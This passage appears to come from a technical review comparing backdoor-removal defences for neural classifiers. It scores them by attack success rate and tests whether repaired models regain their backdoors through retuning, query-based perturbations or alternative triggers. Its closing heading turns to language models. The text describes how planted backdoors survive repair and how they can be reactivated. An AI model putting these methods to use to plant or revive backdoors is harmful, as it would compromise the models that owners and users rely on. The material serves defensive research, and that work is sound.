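In the 2026 re-test, the two routes again performed about equally well against simple attacks. On BadNets, all five methods reduced the ASR to between 1.1% and 2.4%. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of Input-Aware to 2.70%, although it had rarely found the right target label for that attack in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Either it recovered an alternative trigger or the additional training on clean images caused most of the drop, so the low ASR is weak evidence that recovery succeeded.

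On Blended, Zhu and colleagues measured 0.00% for Neural Cleanse and 46.40% for I-BAU, the opposite of the 2021 ranking. The difference in scale can't explain a reversal that large. A defender who relied on either paper alone would choose the wrong method for the other paper's model.

### More target labels

The strongest result for worst-case training is on attacks with many targets. In the all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, where one trigger moves every class into the next, the ASR before repair was 85.02%. Neural Cleanse left 82.88%, DeepInspect left 56.38%, and TABOR found no trigger. I-BAU cut it to 10.46%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.38% to 80.34%. On GTSRB, TABOR left 47.07% and I-BAU left 0.04%, with no loss of accuracy.

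Zeng and colleagues also planted seven triggers with seven different targets in one model:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 average ASR | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.96% | 98.37% | 97.18% | 99.37% |
| Neural Cleanse | no trigger found | no trigger found | 68.72% | 10.87% |
| DeepInspect | 83.74% | 30.37% | 99.33% | 7.21% |
| TABOR | 84.04% | 40.68% | 76.38% | 11.89% |
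| I-BAU | 77.44% | 12.96% | 99.09% | 4.18% |

The recovery methods did much worse on CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten labels were targets, than on GTSRB, where seven of 43 were. This is expected of methods that look for a few unusual labels. On GTSRB, DeepInspect came close to I-BAU on both measures, so recovery can handle several targets as long as most labels are clean. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU removed far more of the backdoors but lost 8.5 points of accuracy, while DeepInspect lost about two.

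These tests partly measure the outlier rule, because Zeng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse as originally described and unlearned only the triggers that the rule flagged. A defender can skip the rule and unlearn the recovered pattern for every label, as Wang and colleagues did with 43 traffic-sign labels, but this would probably work less well against the all-to-all attack, whose trigger has no single target.

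BTI-DBF doesn't scan labels, so it might handle attacks with many target labels better than the older recovery methods do. Neither comparison tests this, because the 2021 one predates BTI-DBF and the 2026 one includes only attacks with a single target label. There is therefore good evidence that worst-case training handles many-target attacks better than Neural Cleanse, TABOR and DeepInspect do, but not that it handles them better than newer recovery methods.

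### Fewer clean images

Both routes depend on the clean set. Zeng and colleagues varied its size for a CIFAR-10 model with the Trojan watermark, which had 84.92% clean accuracy and an ASR of 99.96% before repair. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR:

| Clean images | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 81.76% / 6.02% | 82.88% / 7.24% | 83.58% / 3.42% |
| 2,500 | 78.39% / 6.53% | 80.63% / 10.07% | 82.21% / 6.96% |
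| 500 | 78.24% / 25.66% | 80.17% / 1.14% | 80.07% / 5.20% |
| 100 | 84.10% / 99.92% | 69.51% / 1.12% | 76.90% / 4.00% |

With 100 images, or ten per class, Neural Cleanse left a model that behaved almost exactly like the original backdoored model. So did TABOR, with an attack success rate of 99.69%. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the repair hardly altered either model, perhaps because the outlier rule flagged no label.

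DeepInspect shows that trigger recovery doesn't need a large clean set, since its ASR was lower than I-BAU's with both 500 and 100 images. But with 100 images its accuracy fell by about 15 points, compared with 8 for I-BAU. Zeng and colleagues count a loss of more than 10 points as a failure, so they say that every method except I-BAU failed in this setting. That threshold is reasonable, but an owner who cares more about removing the backdoor than about accuracy might see little difference between DeepInspect's 69.51% and I-BAU's 76.90%.

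This experiment also used a trigger that is well suited to search. The Trojan watermark is one of the two optimised triggers that I-BAU unlearned most easily in the seven-trigger model. I-BAU may need more than 100 images for triggers that are harder to find.

The number of images per class may matter as much as the total. Zhu and colleagues gave the defender 5,000 Tiny-ImageNet images, only 25 for each of the 200 classes. Average clean accuracy was 47.20% before repair. It fell to 37.00% with I-BAU and 37.84% with SAU, but the recovery methods kept it higher, at 44.38% with Neural Cleanse and 41.15% with BTI-DBF. This fits the argument that a narrow repair does less harm, though the experiment didn't vary the size of the clean set and so can't isolate the effect of size.

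### Entangled triggers

Most of the large failures in the CIFAR-10 re-test come from SIG and Narcissus. The last column of this table recalculates the average ASR without them:

| Method | Route | Clean accuracy | ASR, all eight attacks | ASR without SIG and Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 89.91% | 99.64% | 99.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | Recovery | 89.17% | 28.06% | 7.3% |
| BTI-DBF | Recovery | 85.12% | 16.83% | 8.3% |
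| I-BAU | Worst case | 86.78% | 33.77% | 12.8% |
| SAU | Worst case | 83.82% | 9.96% | 5.7% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | Worst case | 85.60% | 1.41% | 1.4% |

Without those two attacks, the first four methods are within about seven points of one another. Leaving out Blended as well would lower I-BAU's remaining 12.8% to 6.1%. Neural Cleanse also has the highest clean accuracy, less than a point below the unrepaired model. It is arguably the best choice in this table for an owner who expects only ordinary triggers, although it is the oldest method there.

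The older methods on both routes failed against SIG, one of the two entangled attacks. ASR was still 99.57% after Neural Cleanse, 93.62% after I-BAU and 83.26% after BTI-DBF. SAU reduced it to 35.22%, and only BI-BAU brought it close to zero, at 0.51%. On Narcissus, the other entangled attack, the recovery method BTI-DBF had the lowest ASR at 1.44%, followed by BI-BAU at 2.24%, SAU at 10.30%, Neural Cleanse at 80.88% and I-BAU at 99.68%.

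Zhu and colleagues write that BTI-DBF fails against Narcissus with an attack success rate of 80.88%, and use this to argue that recovery fails when clean and backdoor features overlap. But in their own results that figure belongs to Neural Cleanse, and BTI-DBF's rate on Narcissus is 1.44% in both of the CIFAR-10 tables that include it. BTI-DBF did fail against SIG, which still supports their argument, but Narcissus, their other main example, does not.

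Unlearning can also remove SIG and Narcissus without much damage if the trigger is known. When Zhu and colleagues unlearned the attacker's real triggered images, the ASR fell to 0.00% for SIG and 0.48% for Narcissus, and clean accuracy dropped by 2.9 and 4.9 points. In the main comparison, BI-BAU lost 10.5 points on SIG and 8.9 on Narcissus. So BTI-DBF failed on SIG because it didn't find a good enough trigger, which a better search could in principle fix. This is the best evidence for continuing to work on recovery, since it suggests that not knowing the trigger hurts defenses more on entangled attacks than on ordinary ones.

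Zhu and colleagues also tested Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, two attacks that make triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network. BTI-DBF left an ASR of 30.40% on Adap-Blend and 16.80% on Adap-Patch, while SAU left 5.50% and 31.90%. BI-BAU left the lowest ASR of the three on both attacks, at 2.50% and 14.90%, but it still didn't handle Adap-Patch well. The results for BTI-DBF and SAU don't favour either route, because each did better on one of the attacks.

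### Other datasets and networks

BI-BAU's clear lead on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to the other datasets. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Tiny-ImageNet with eight attacks and on GTSRB with seven (Narcissus is missing there), using a VGG19 network for GTSRB:

| Method | Tiny-ImageNet clean accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet ASR | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.20% | 99.35% | 96.66% | 86.80% |
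| Neural Cleanse | 44.38% | 21.51% | 96.32% | 41.37% |
| BTI-DBF | 41.15% | 1.40% | 97.15% | 6.91% |
| I-BAU | 37.00% | 46.45% | 95.61% | 39.93% |
| SAU | 37.84% | 21.96% | 94.88% | 12.10% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 41.07% | 4.39% | 93.87% | 3.53% |

The Tiny-ImageNet figures for BI-BAU are recalculated from the results for the eight attacks, because the averages Zhu and colleagues report (39.78% clean accuracy and 1.90% ASR) don't match those results.

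BTI-DBF did much better than I-BAU and SAU on both datasets, and about as well as BI-BAU. On Tiny-ImageNet, it had a lower ASR than BI-BAU at nearly the same accuracy. On GTSRB its ASR was higher, almost entirely because of SIG, where its ASR was 45.58% compared with 17.88% for BI-BAU. Over the other six GTSRB attacks, BTI-DBF had an average ASR of 0.5%, compared with 1.1% for BI-BAU, and its accuracy was about three points higher. BI-BAU also had the advantage of settings chosen for each attack.

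These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Zhu and colleagues that every method but theirs performs poorly or fails on SIG. On Tiny-ImageNet, BTI-DBF left an attack success rate of 11.01%, while BI-BAU left 8.50% without the target label and 21.06% with it. Having the target label also made BI-BAU worse on GTSRB, where it left 67.77% on Blended.

Some of the Neural Cleanse results seem to come from a problem with the rerun. BadNets still had an ASR of 93.63% on GTSRB after the defense, although Wang and colleagues had brought the ASR of the same kind of patch below 7% in every model they tried. Neural Cleanse was designed for this attack, so the failure suggests that the outlier rule missed the target label or that the settings didn't suit the network. Neural Cleanse's 41.37% average on GTSRB is therefore a doubtful measure of what trigger recovery can do there.

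There is little evidence on larger or more recent designs. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a vision transformer, as a CIFAR-10 classifier with ten different backdoors. BI-BAU cut the average ASR from 85.37% to 5.40% and clean accuracy from 95.17% to 87.11%. The drop in clean accuracy ranged from 2.3 points for ISSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image, to 22.3 points for Blended. They did not test any trigger-recovery method on this model.

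For CLIP itself, used with captions, they compared BI-BAU only with CleanCLIP, which repairs a model by further training without recovering a trigger or searching for a worst-case one. BadCLIP still had an ASR of 92.12% after CleanCLIP, while BI-BAU reduced it to a low level. They did not include *InverTune*, the recovery method that Sun and colleagues had tested against the same attack. Both routes therefore have reported successes against BadCLIP, but from separate experiments with different set-ups.

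### Running time

Worst-case training is usually faster. Zeng and colleagues timed how long each method took to bring the ASR below 20% for attacks with one trigger and one target:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 385 s | 1,865 s |
| DeepInspect | 394 s | 472 s |
| TABOR | 1,123 s | 3,530 s |
| I-BAU | 7 s | 8 s |

Neural Cleanse's label scan took roughly 40 seconds per label on both datasets. DeepInspect and I-BAU don't search label by label, so they took only slightly longer on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10.

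A defender can't measure the ASR, though, so they wouldn't know that seven seconds had been enough. I-BAU took more than 200 rounds on the seven-trigger CIFAR-10 model. If each round takes about seven seconds, that is over 20 minutes, several times as long as Neural Cleanse needed for a single trigger. Neural Cleanse found nothing on the seven-trigger model, so I-BAU is still the better choice there, though not for its speed.

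Zhu and colleagues also found that the recovery methods, Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF, were the slowest. Pruning methods were the fastest, and one took about two seconds. BI-BAU took 418 seconds for 20 passes through the data on the ResNet-18, compared with 308 seconds for the reference, standard training. On the vision transformer, it took 947 seconds, compared with 578. SAU and I-BAU were somewhat faster than BI-BAU. The methods that work best against entangled triggers therefore take minutes, as Neural Cleanse does on a dataset with ten classes, so the difference in speed matters most when there are hundreds of labels to scan.

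### How reliable the comparisons are

Zeng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues each found their own method best overall. I-BAU fell from best in 2021 to worst of the five methods in the CIFAR-10 re-test, which is roughly what one would expect if each group tuned its own method more carefully than its rivals'. The hardware may matter too. Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU took more rounds to remove backdoors on two other graphics cards, and they recommend using the card they used to reproduce their exact results.

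BTI-DBF's reported results vary by more than the gap between the two routes. For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues report an ASR after repair of 5.60% in one table and 82.60% in another. The unrepaired model has the same accuracy and ASR in both tables, but the repaired model's clean accuracy also differs (83.57% and 88.87%), so the tables look like two runs or two settings rather than a misprint. For Refool on GTSRB, BTI-DBF's ASR is 1.74% in one table and 57.41% in another. Using the second CIFAR-10 table would raise BTI-DBF's average ASR over the eight attacks from 16.83% to 25.9%.

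This variation weakens the case for BTI-DBF more than a somewhat higher average ASR would. A defender usually repairs a model once and can't measure the ASR afterwards, so a method that works very well in one run and fails in the next gives little assurance. In principle, a defender could inspect the recovered images for signs of a bad run, but neither paper tests this. BI-BAU's results for an unknown target also varied, though less, with an average ASR over the same eight attacks of 1.41% in one table and 2.7% in the other.

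In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute unreliable conclusions across the field to differing set-ups and poor reproducibility. They built a shared codebase with 16 attacks and 27 defences and used it to evaluate 11,492 combinations of attack, defence, network, dataset and poisoning rate. The code includes Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and SAU, so anyone can run the older methods from both routes on the same poisoned models.

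*BackdoorBench* is more neutral than either of the two comparisons, but not fully independent, since three of SAU's four inventors co-wrote it. Zhu and colleagues took their attacks from it, which makes the attacks more comparable with other work but doesn't standardise how they tuned the defences. The 2024 version doesn't include BTI-DBF, and BI-BAU came later, so its results don't show which of the two strongest methods in the re-test is better. Finding out would take several runs per attack on the same models, with one setting for each method chosen before anyone knows the attack.

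## Whether the backdoor is gone when its trigger stops working

The comparisons so far scored each repair by the ASR of the attacker's own trigger, which can fall to zero while much of the backdoor remains. Suppose a repair changes the three-weight model's poisoned weights from $(1,2,1.5)$ to $(1,0.9,0.7)$. A clean input with the attacker's trigger $(0,1,0)$ now scores $-1+0.9=-0.1$, which is the correct answer, so the ASR is zero. But a slightly stronger trigger, $(0,1.2,0)$, still flips the answer, and so does $(0,1,0.2)$. Raising the second weight by just over 0.1 would make the original trigger work again, whereas in a clean model, whose second weight is zero, that weight would have to rise by more than 1.

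To check for remnants of a backdoor after its trigger stops working, researchers either search the repaired model for other inputs that produce the target label, or train it briefly on a few poisoned examples and see how fast the backdoor returns.

### One region, many triggers

Abad and colleagues, in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, treat a backdoor as a region inside the network. They split the network into a feature extractor $\varphi$, which turns an image into a list of features, and a final classifier $g$, which turns the features into a label. The backdoor region is

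$$R_t=\{z : g(z)=y_t\},$$

the set of features to which the classifier gives the target label $y_t$. The attacker's trigger moves images into this region, and an alternative trigger is any other change that does the same for most images. Abad and colleagues compare the network to a hash function, which compresses long inputs into short outputs. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Nothing in poisoned training has that effect, so one would expect different triggers to "collide".

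To estimate how the trigger moves images into the region, they run correctly classified images through the backdoored network with and without the trigger and average the features of each group. The backdoor direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}.$$

Computing $d$ requires the attacker's trigger, so the method is mainly useful to researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. To test $d$, Abad and colleagues fed 100 CIFAR-10 images to a model with a BadNets backdoor and moved the images' features along $d$ without changing the images. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% when they moved the full distance.

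The argument that alternative triggers must exist starts from the network's last layer, which computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the features. If the trigger changes an image's features by $d_x$, the target's score changes by $w_t\cdot d_x$, where $w_t$ are the target's weights. These weights split into a part along $d$ and a part $\hat w_t$ perpendicular to it, so

$$w_t\cdot d_x=\hat w_t\cdot d_x+v_t\,(d\cdot d_x).$$

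In the experiments, $v_t$ was large for the target label, and the corresponding values for the other labels were small. The term with $\hat w_t$ should be small, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The target's score therefore depends mostly on how far the features shift along $d$, regardless of which change to the image caused the shift. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and these networks reduce it to 512 features, so many different changes to the image produce the same shift.

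The same thing happens in the poisoned three-weight model, where any change $(0,\delta_2,\delta_3)$ with $2\delta_2+1.5\delta_3>1$ flips a clean input.

Abad and colleagues call this a theoretical proof, which overstates it. They give no formal theorem, and they show that many changes produce the shift, but not that any of them is small. Clean classifiers also compress many inputs into few features and have a region of features for each label.

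### Searching a repaired model

Their feature-guided attack looks for an altered image $x'$ that maximises

$$-L\big(f(x'),y_t\big)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x'),d\rangle .$$

The first term is large when the network $f$ gives $x'$ the target label, and the second increases as the features of $x'$ lie further along $d$. The search starts from a copy of the image with a little random noise, takes up to 200 gradient steps, and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. It runs separately for each image, so the alternative trigger is a different pattern on each one.

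Abad and colleagues ran this search on CIFAR-10 models repaired with either BAN or Neural Attention Distillation (NAD). BAN perturbs neurons, as ANP does, but then fine-tunes the network to withstand the noise instead of deleting neurons. NAD fine-tunes the suspect network until its intermediate layers respond to the same parts of an image as those of a clean "teacher" network.

| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
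|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after defences, which is higher than any figure in this table. Even so, the alternatives succeed far more often than the original trigger. NAD did somewhat better than BAN on average, but alternative triggers still succeeded on most images, even though Abad and colleagues trained NAD's teacher on the entire unpoisoned dataset. A real defender with that much clean data would simply use the teacher.

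They also tried ordinary unlearning with the attacker's real trigger. This brought the ASR close to chance for every attack except Input-Aware, but alternative triggers often still worked, whether they were found before the repair or in a new search afterward.

Finally, they used alternative triggers to repair the model. They generated triggers that changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels, fine-tuned the model on them with correct labels, and searched for new ones. On CIFAR-10 this did almost nothing against BadNets, WaNet and Blended. Both the triggers used in the repair and the newly generated ones still succeeded more than 95% of the time on both network designs.

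### Would a clean model do any better?

These results show that the repaired models are easy to fool, but they are evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the same search fools clean models less easily, since clean models have adversarial examples too. Changing each image separately to produce a chosen label is a standard attack on ordinary classifiers, and it normally succeeds at these budgets. Abad and colleagues did not run their search on a clean model. They tested clean models only with the attacker's original triggers, which had no effect.

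Several of their own results suggest that ordinary weaknesses explain much of the success. A plain targeted attack, which drops the term with $d$, did about as well as the feature-guided attack. On unrepaired CIFAR-10 models, with changes of at most 8 levels, the plain attack succeeded on 98.18% of images for BadNets, 96.99% for Blended and 99.07% for WaNet. On the TinyImageNet BadNets model, with changes of at most 32 levels, it succeeded on 93.20%, compared with 89.48% for the feature-guided attack. The feature-guided perturbations lined up better with $d$, but the attack's objective rewards that alignment.

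The Input-Aware model provides similar evidence. Its backdoor was strong, with an ASR of 88.32% for the original trigger, but the plain attack succeeded on only 22.34% of images at 8 levels. So the success of such a search isn't a good measure of a backdoor's strength.

Unlearning the alternative triggers hardly changed the model's vulnerability to them. For BadNets, the plain attack succeeded on 98.18% of images before the repair, and the feature-guided attack succeeded on 97.24% afterwards. On TinyImageNet the two figures were 34.49% and 34.32%. One would expect so little change from training on a fixed batch of adversarial examples without recomputing them. Abad and colleagues count Input-Aware as a partial success because the attack success rate ended near chance on one network, but the search was already weak there before any unlearning.

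Running the same search on a clean model, and on the backdoored model towards each of the nine other labels, would resolve most of this uncertainty with fairly little compute. The search's success on the original label could count as evidence of a backdoor only if it exceeded those baselines.

An attacker who can compute a fresh perturbation for every image doesn't need a backdoor, since the same method works on clean models. An alternative trigger that works on every input would be much more worrying, because anyone could reuse it without further access to the model. Abad and colleagues call such universal triggers the strongest possible evidence and leave them for future work. Neural Cleanse recovered universal patterns on the Trojan Attack models that looked quite unlike the planted ones, which is better evidence that universal alternative triggers exist.

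When Abad and colleagues ran an untargeted search separately on each image, the errors were spread over many labels, and the target label was among the rarest. In the WaNet model, only 1.03% of the perturbed images received it. Such a search crosses the nearest boundary, which for most images apparently doesn't lead into the backdoor region. In worst-case training, I-BAU partly avoids this problem by using a single perturbation shared across images. SAU doesn't require a shared perturbation, so much of its training probably goes toward weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor.

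### When the trigger moves to another label

A repair can also remove the link between the trigger and the target label while the trigger still affects the model's answer. In *Don't Shift the Trigger*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) report this for gradient-ascent unlearning, which trains the model not to predict the attacker's label on triggered inputs, whereas ordinary unlearning trains it to predict the correct label. They found that gradient ascent shifts the trigger's effect to other classes, which they call trigger shifting.

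The gradient suggests why this can happen. The loss that the method maximises is $L=-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the target label. Its derivatives with respect to the labels' scores $z$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}=-(1-p_t),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j\quad(j\neq t).$$

Each update lowers the target's score and raises every other label's score in proportion to that label's current probability. The objective doesn't include the correct label. If "yield" is the runner-up on many signs with the yellow square, the update strengthens the link between the square and "yield", which makes "yield" the runner-up on even more signs.

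The objective also has no natural stopping point, because the loss has no upper limit. Training towards a correct label slows down as the model becomes confident, since the gradient shrinks. Here the gradient on the target's score approaches its maximum size as $p_t$ approaches zero.

Zhao and colleagues limit gradient ascent with a penalty that adjusts during training, so that the model doesn't keep unlearning after the backdoor is gone. They report that this removes backdoors and preserves the model's usefulness. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), which proposes a competing method, describes the penalty as a limit on how much probability the model moves among the non-target classes. It accepts that the penalty makes gradient ascent more stable, but objects that the method still works indirectly, by raising a loss instead of explicitly removing the trigger's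 influence on the answer.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that gradient ascent on real triggered examples worked well on CLIP, even against BadCLIP, but was unstable and made the model worse if continued too long. With a recovered trigger instead of the real one, gradient ascent often removed the backdoor but substantially reduced clean accuracy. The paper proposes an alternative, TBAR, which updates the weights only along the direction of a task vector, the change in weights produced by training on a particular task. TBAR resembles the exact reversal that Zhu and colleagues derive, and it kept working under continued training that worsened the results of gradient ascent.

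Trigger shifting lowers the ASR, so the ASR can't detect it. Clean accuracy can't either, because clean images carry no trigger. Accuracy on triggered inputs, scored against their correct labels, is a more useful measure. Neural Cleanse, BTI-DBF, I-BAU and BI-BAU all train towards the correct label, which gives them some protection, but a low ASR from any method is easier to interpret when this accuracy is reported with it.

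### Bringing the backdoor back

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, test a repaired model by trying to reactivate its backdoor. Their retuning attack trains the model for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which carry the trigger and the attacker's label. These poisoned images number less than 1% of those used to plant the backdoor. A clean model can't learn a backdoor from so little poisoned data, so if a repaired model does, part of the old backdoor must have survived.

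Min and colleagues retuned clean models as a control, and their ASR stayed low. It also stayed low for models repaired with the real trigger and correct labels, a method they call exact purification. Models repaired with each practical method they tried, including I-BAU, ANP and BTI-DBF, had a very low ASR at first but quickly regained the backdoor when retuned. The ASR of ANP models rose by about 82 points on average.

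The retuning test assumes the ability to change the model's weights, and anyone who can do that could plant a new backdoor anyway. Retuning is therefore better understood as a measurement than as an attack. The closest realistic danger is that an owner cleans a downloaded model and later fine-tunes it on data that contains a few of the attacker's examples.

The query-based attack leaves the repaired model's weights alone. Min and colleagues train a small network $\phi$ that adds a faint perturbation to each image, at most 16 of 255 levels per pixel. The aim is for the repaired model to respond to the perturbed image as the retuned model responds to the original:

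$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{retuned}}(x),\ f_{\text{repaired}}(x+\epsilon\,\phi(x))\big)\Big].$$

The method converts the change in weights into a change in the image, which the attacker adds to images that already carry the trigger.

The first version also fooled clean models, a problem that the alternative-trigger experiments leave unresolved. Min and colleagues fixed it by adding a second term that requires the exactly purified model, used as a stand-in for a clean model, to keep classifying the perturbed images correctly. After this correction, the perturbations had little effect on clean models or on images without the trigger, but raised the ASR of repaired models by about 66 points on average. This is much stronger evidence of a surviving backdoor than a targeted search provides without a clean model for comparison.

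Only the final step of the attack is query-based. To prepare the perturbations, the attacker needs a retuned copy of the model, triggered images and a model from which the backdoor has been fully removed. Perturbations prepared against one repair method had an average attack success rate of 32.1% on models cleaned by other methods, so the attack is weaker but can still work when the attacker doesn't know which defence was used.

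### How far the repair moves the weights

Min and colleagues explain the difference between exact purification and the other repairs by mixing the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1 .$$

With the practical methods, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, the ASR was still 2% or lower at that point, and the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model made up over 80%. The practical methods stop as soon as the ASR is low, when the weights are still close to backdoored ones.

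In the three-weight model, the incomplete repair $(1,0.9,0.7)$ lets the trigger work again when the mixture is just over 9% poisoned weights. A repair that brought the second weight to zero would keep the trigger from working until the mixture reached 50% poisoned weights.

Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the weights further. At each step it moves temporarily from the current weights $W$ towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient there, and applies it to $W$. The objective is

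$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(f\left(x;\ W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|}\right),y\right)\right],$$

where $\rho$ sets how far the temporary move goes. The training images are clean ones and ones with triggers that BTI-DBF recovered, all correctly labelled. With $\rho=0.5$, the weights $(1,0.9,0.7)$ move temporarily to about $(1,1.30,0.99)$. There, the attacker's trigger raises a clean input's score to $+0.30$, an error, so training keeps lowering the second weight even though the ASR at the current weights is already zero.

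On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24% before retuning and 4.55% after it, compared with 1.34% and 2.22% for exact purification. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR after retuning was 7.48%. Min and colleagues varied $\rho$ across the CIFAR-10 attacks, but they also suggest that a defender could choose $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed floor, such as 92%.

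### Scores after reactivation

Zhu and colleagues applied both tests to methods from each route, using ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Their retuning used one to five poisoned images per attack, mixed with clean ones. Unlearning with the real trigger is the same kind of repair as exact purification.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after retuning | ASR after queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.3% | 97.0% | | |
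| Unlearning with the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |

Retuning the models changes the ranking. SAU had the lowest ASR of the older methods before retuning and the highest afterwards. On BadNets, the simplest attack, its ASR rose from 3.0% to 96.9%. BTI-DBF's ASR on Narcissus rose from 1.4%, which had looked like its best result against an entangled attack, to 95.4%.

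Unlearning with the real trigger gives the best result in every column except the unrepaired model's accuracy, but one attack, Refool, accounts for most of its 10.0% retuning average. Retuning raised Refool from 2.6% to 70.8%. Without Refool, the average is 3.3% for the real trigger and 12.6% for BI-BAU, a wider gap than in the table. Zhu and colleagues say that clean models resist retuning, but their tables contain no clean model for comparison. Refool may be easy to learn from two examples, in which case its 70.8% is not evidence of an incomplete repair.

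The other datasets give a similar picture. These are the average ASRs after retuning, with BI-BAU in the version that knows the target label:

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with the real trigger | 10.0% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 68.3% | 76.0% | 35.5% |
| PAM | 45.2% | 64.6% | 31.9% |
| ANP | 51.4% | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| SAU | 77.7% | 85.5% | 45.6% |
| BI-BAU, target known | 16.7% | 13.5% | 11.3% |

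Defenders usually don't know the target label, which matters on Tiny-ImageNet. Without it, the average attack success rate after BI-BAU and retuning was 31.9%, with 96.7% for SIG and 66.7% for Narcissus. On the vision transformer, BI-BAU without the target label cut BadNets' success rate to 3.3%, but retuning brought it back to 55.0%. In these tests, BI-BAU clearly resists reactivation better than its competitors, but not reliably.

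The figures for PAM need some caution because two groups got very different results. Zhu and colleagues report that retuning restored BadNets to 58.1% after PAM, while Min and colleagues measured 1.47% on the same dataset, network design and poisoning rate. Clean accuracy also differed, at 85.8% and 91.8% respectively. Each group was comparing its own method with others, and PAM depends on a well-chosen $\rho$, so its true performance probably lies between the two results.

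Zhu and colleagues also compared activations inside the networks, using a score that another group introduced in 2024. It measures whether the neurons that respond most to the trigger behave, on triggered images, more like those of the backdoored model or those of a clean one. On the rescaled version in their tables, a clean model would score about 0.12 and the original backdoored model about 0.88. Zhu and colleagues take BI-BAU's low scores to confirm that it removes the backdoor in depth.

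The scores don't support that very well, because they don't track what happens under retuning. Averaged over the seven attacks listed, BI-BAU scores 0.11 and SAU 0.12, yet retuning brought SAU's backdoors back in most cases. ANP scores 0.62 on BadNets, which suggests a largely intact backdoor, but retuning raised its ASR only to 3.6%. Either the score misses the part of the backdoor that retuning uses, or it counts activations that no longer affect the model's output.

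### What reactivation means for each route

The results with the real trigger are the best argument for trying to recover triggers. A defender who knows the exact trigger gets a lower ASR, higher clean accuracy and a repair that mostly survives retuning, using a simple procedure that needs no search. Reconstructed triggers currently work much less well. Min and colleagues attribute the gap to recovery methods that miss some of the backdoor's features.

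That explanation is probably incomplete. *REFINE* reports that BTI-DBF reproduces a BadNets patch well, but in tests by Zhu and colleagues, retuning raised the ASR of BadNets on models repaired with BTI-DBF from 5.4% to 88.6%. PAM trains on triggers from the same recovery method and held up better on average, so some of the gap comes from how the defender updates the weights and can be closed without a more accurate trigger.

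Worst-case training doesn't guarantee deeper removal either. SAU is the clearest example, and plain adversarial training also failed the retuning test when Zhu and colleagues compared it with BI-BAU. Queries alone raised the average ASR of plain adversarial training to 32.8%. Most of BI-BAU's advantage came from the terms that steer it towards the backdoor, one of which pushes weights away from their poisoned values, much as PAM does with recovered triggers. PAM recovers the trigger first and BI-BAU trains against the worst case, but both were designed to move the weights away from their poisoned values. Each resisted retuning better than the method it most resembles, which is BTI-DBF for PAM and plain adversarial training for BI-BAU.

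A defender needs the attacker's trigger to run the retuning test properly. A defender who has only a recovered trigger could approximate the test by retuning a copy of the repaired model on a few images that carry the recovered pattern and the suspected target label. If the backdoor came back quickly, that would suggest the repair was shallow. A slow return would be weaker evidence that the repair was thorough, because the recovered pattern may not use all the features that the attacker's trigger uses.

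## Language models: finding the trigger text and training against it

When Zhu and colleagues repaired image classifiers with the attacker's real trigger, the repairs did less damage and lasted better than those of any method that had to guess the trigger. Defenders of language models would like to do the same, but their trigger is usually text, which is much harder to search for than a patch of pixels. Some methods search for the text anyway. Others train the model against a substitute, and whether that helps seems to depend a lot on the substitute.

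### Why text is harder to search

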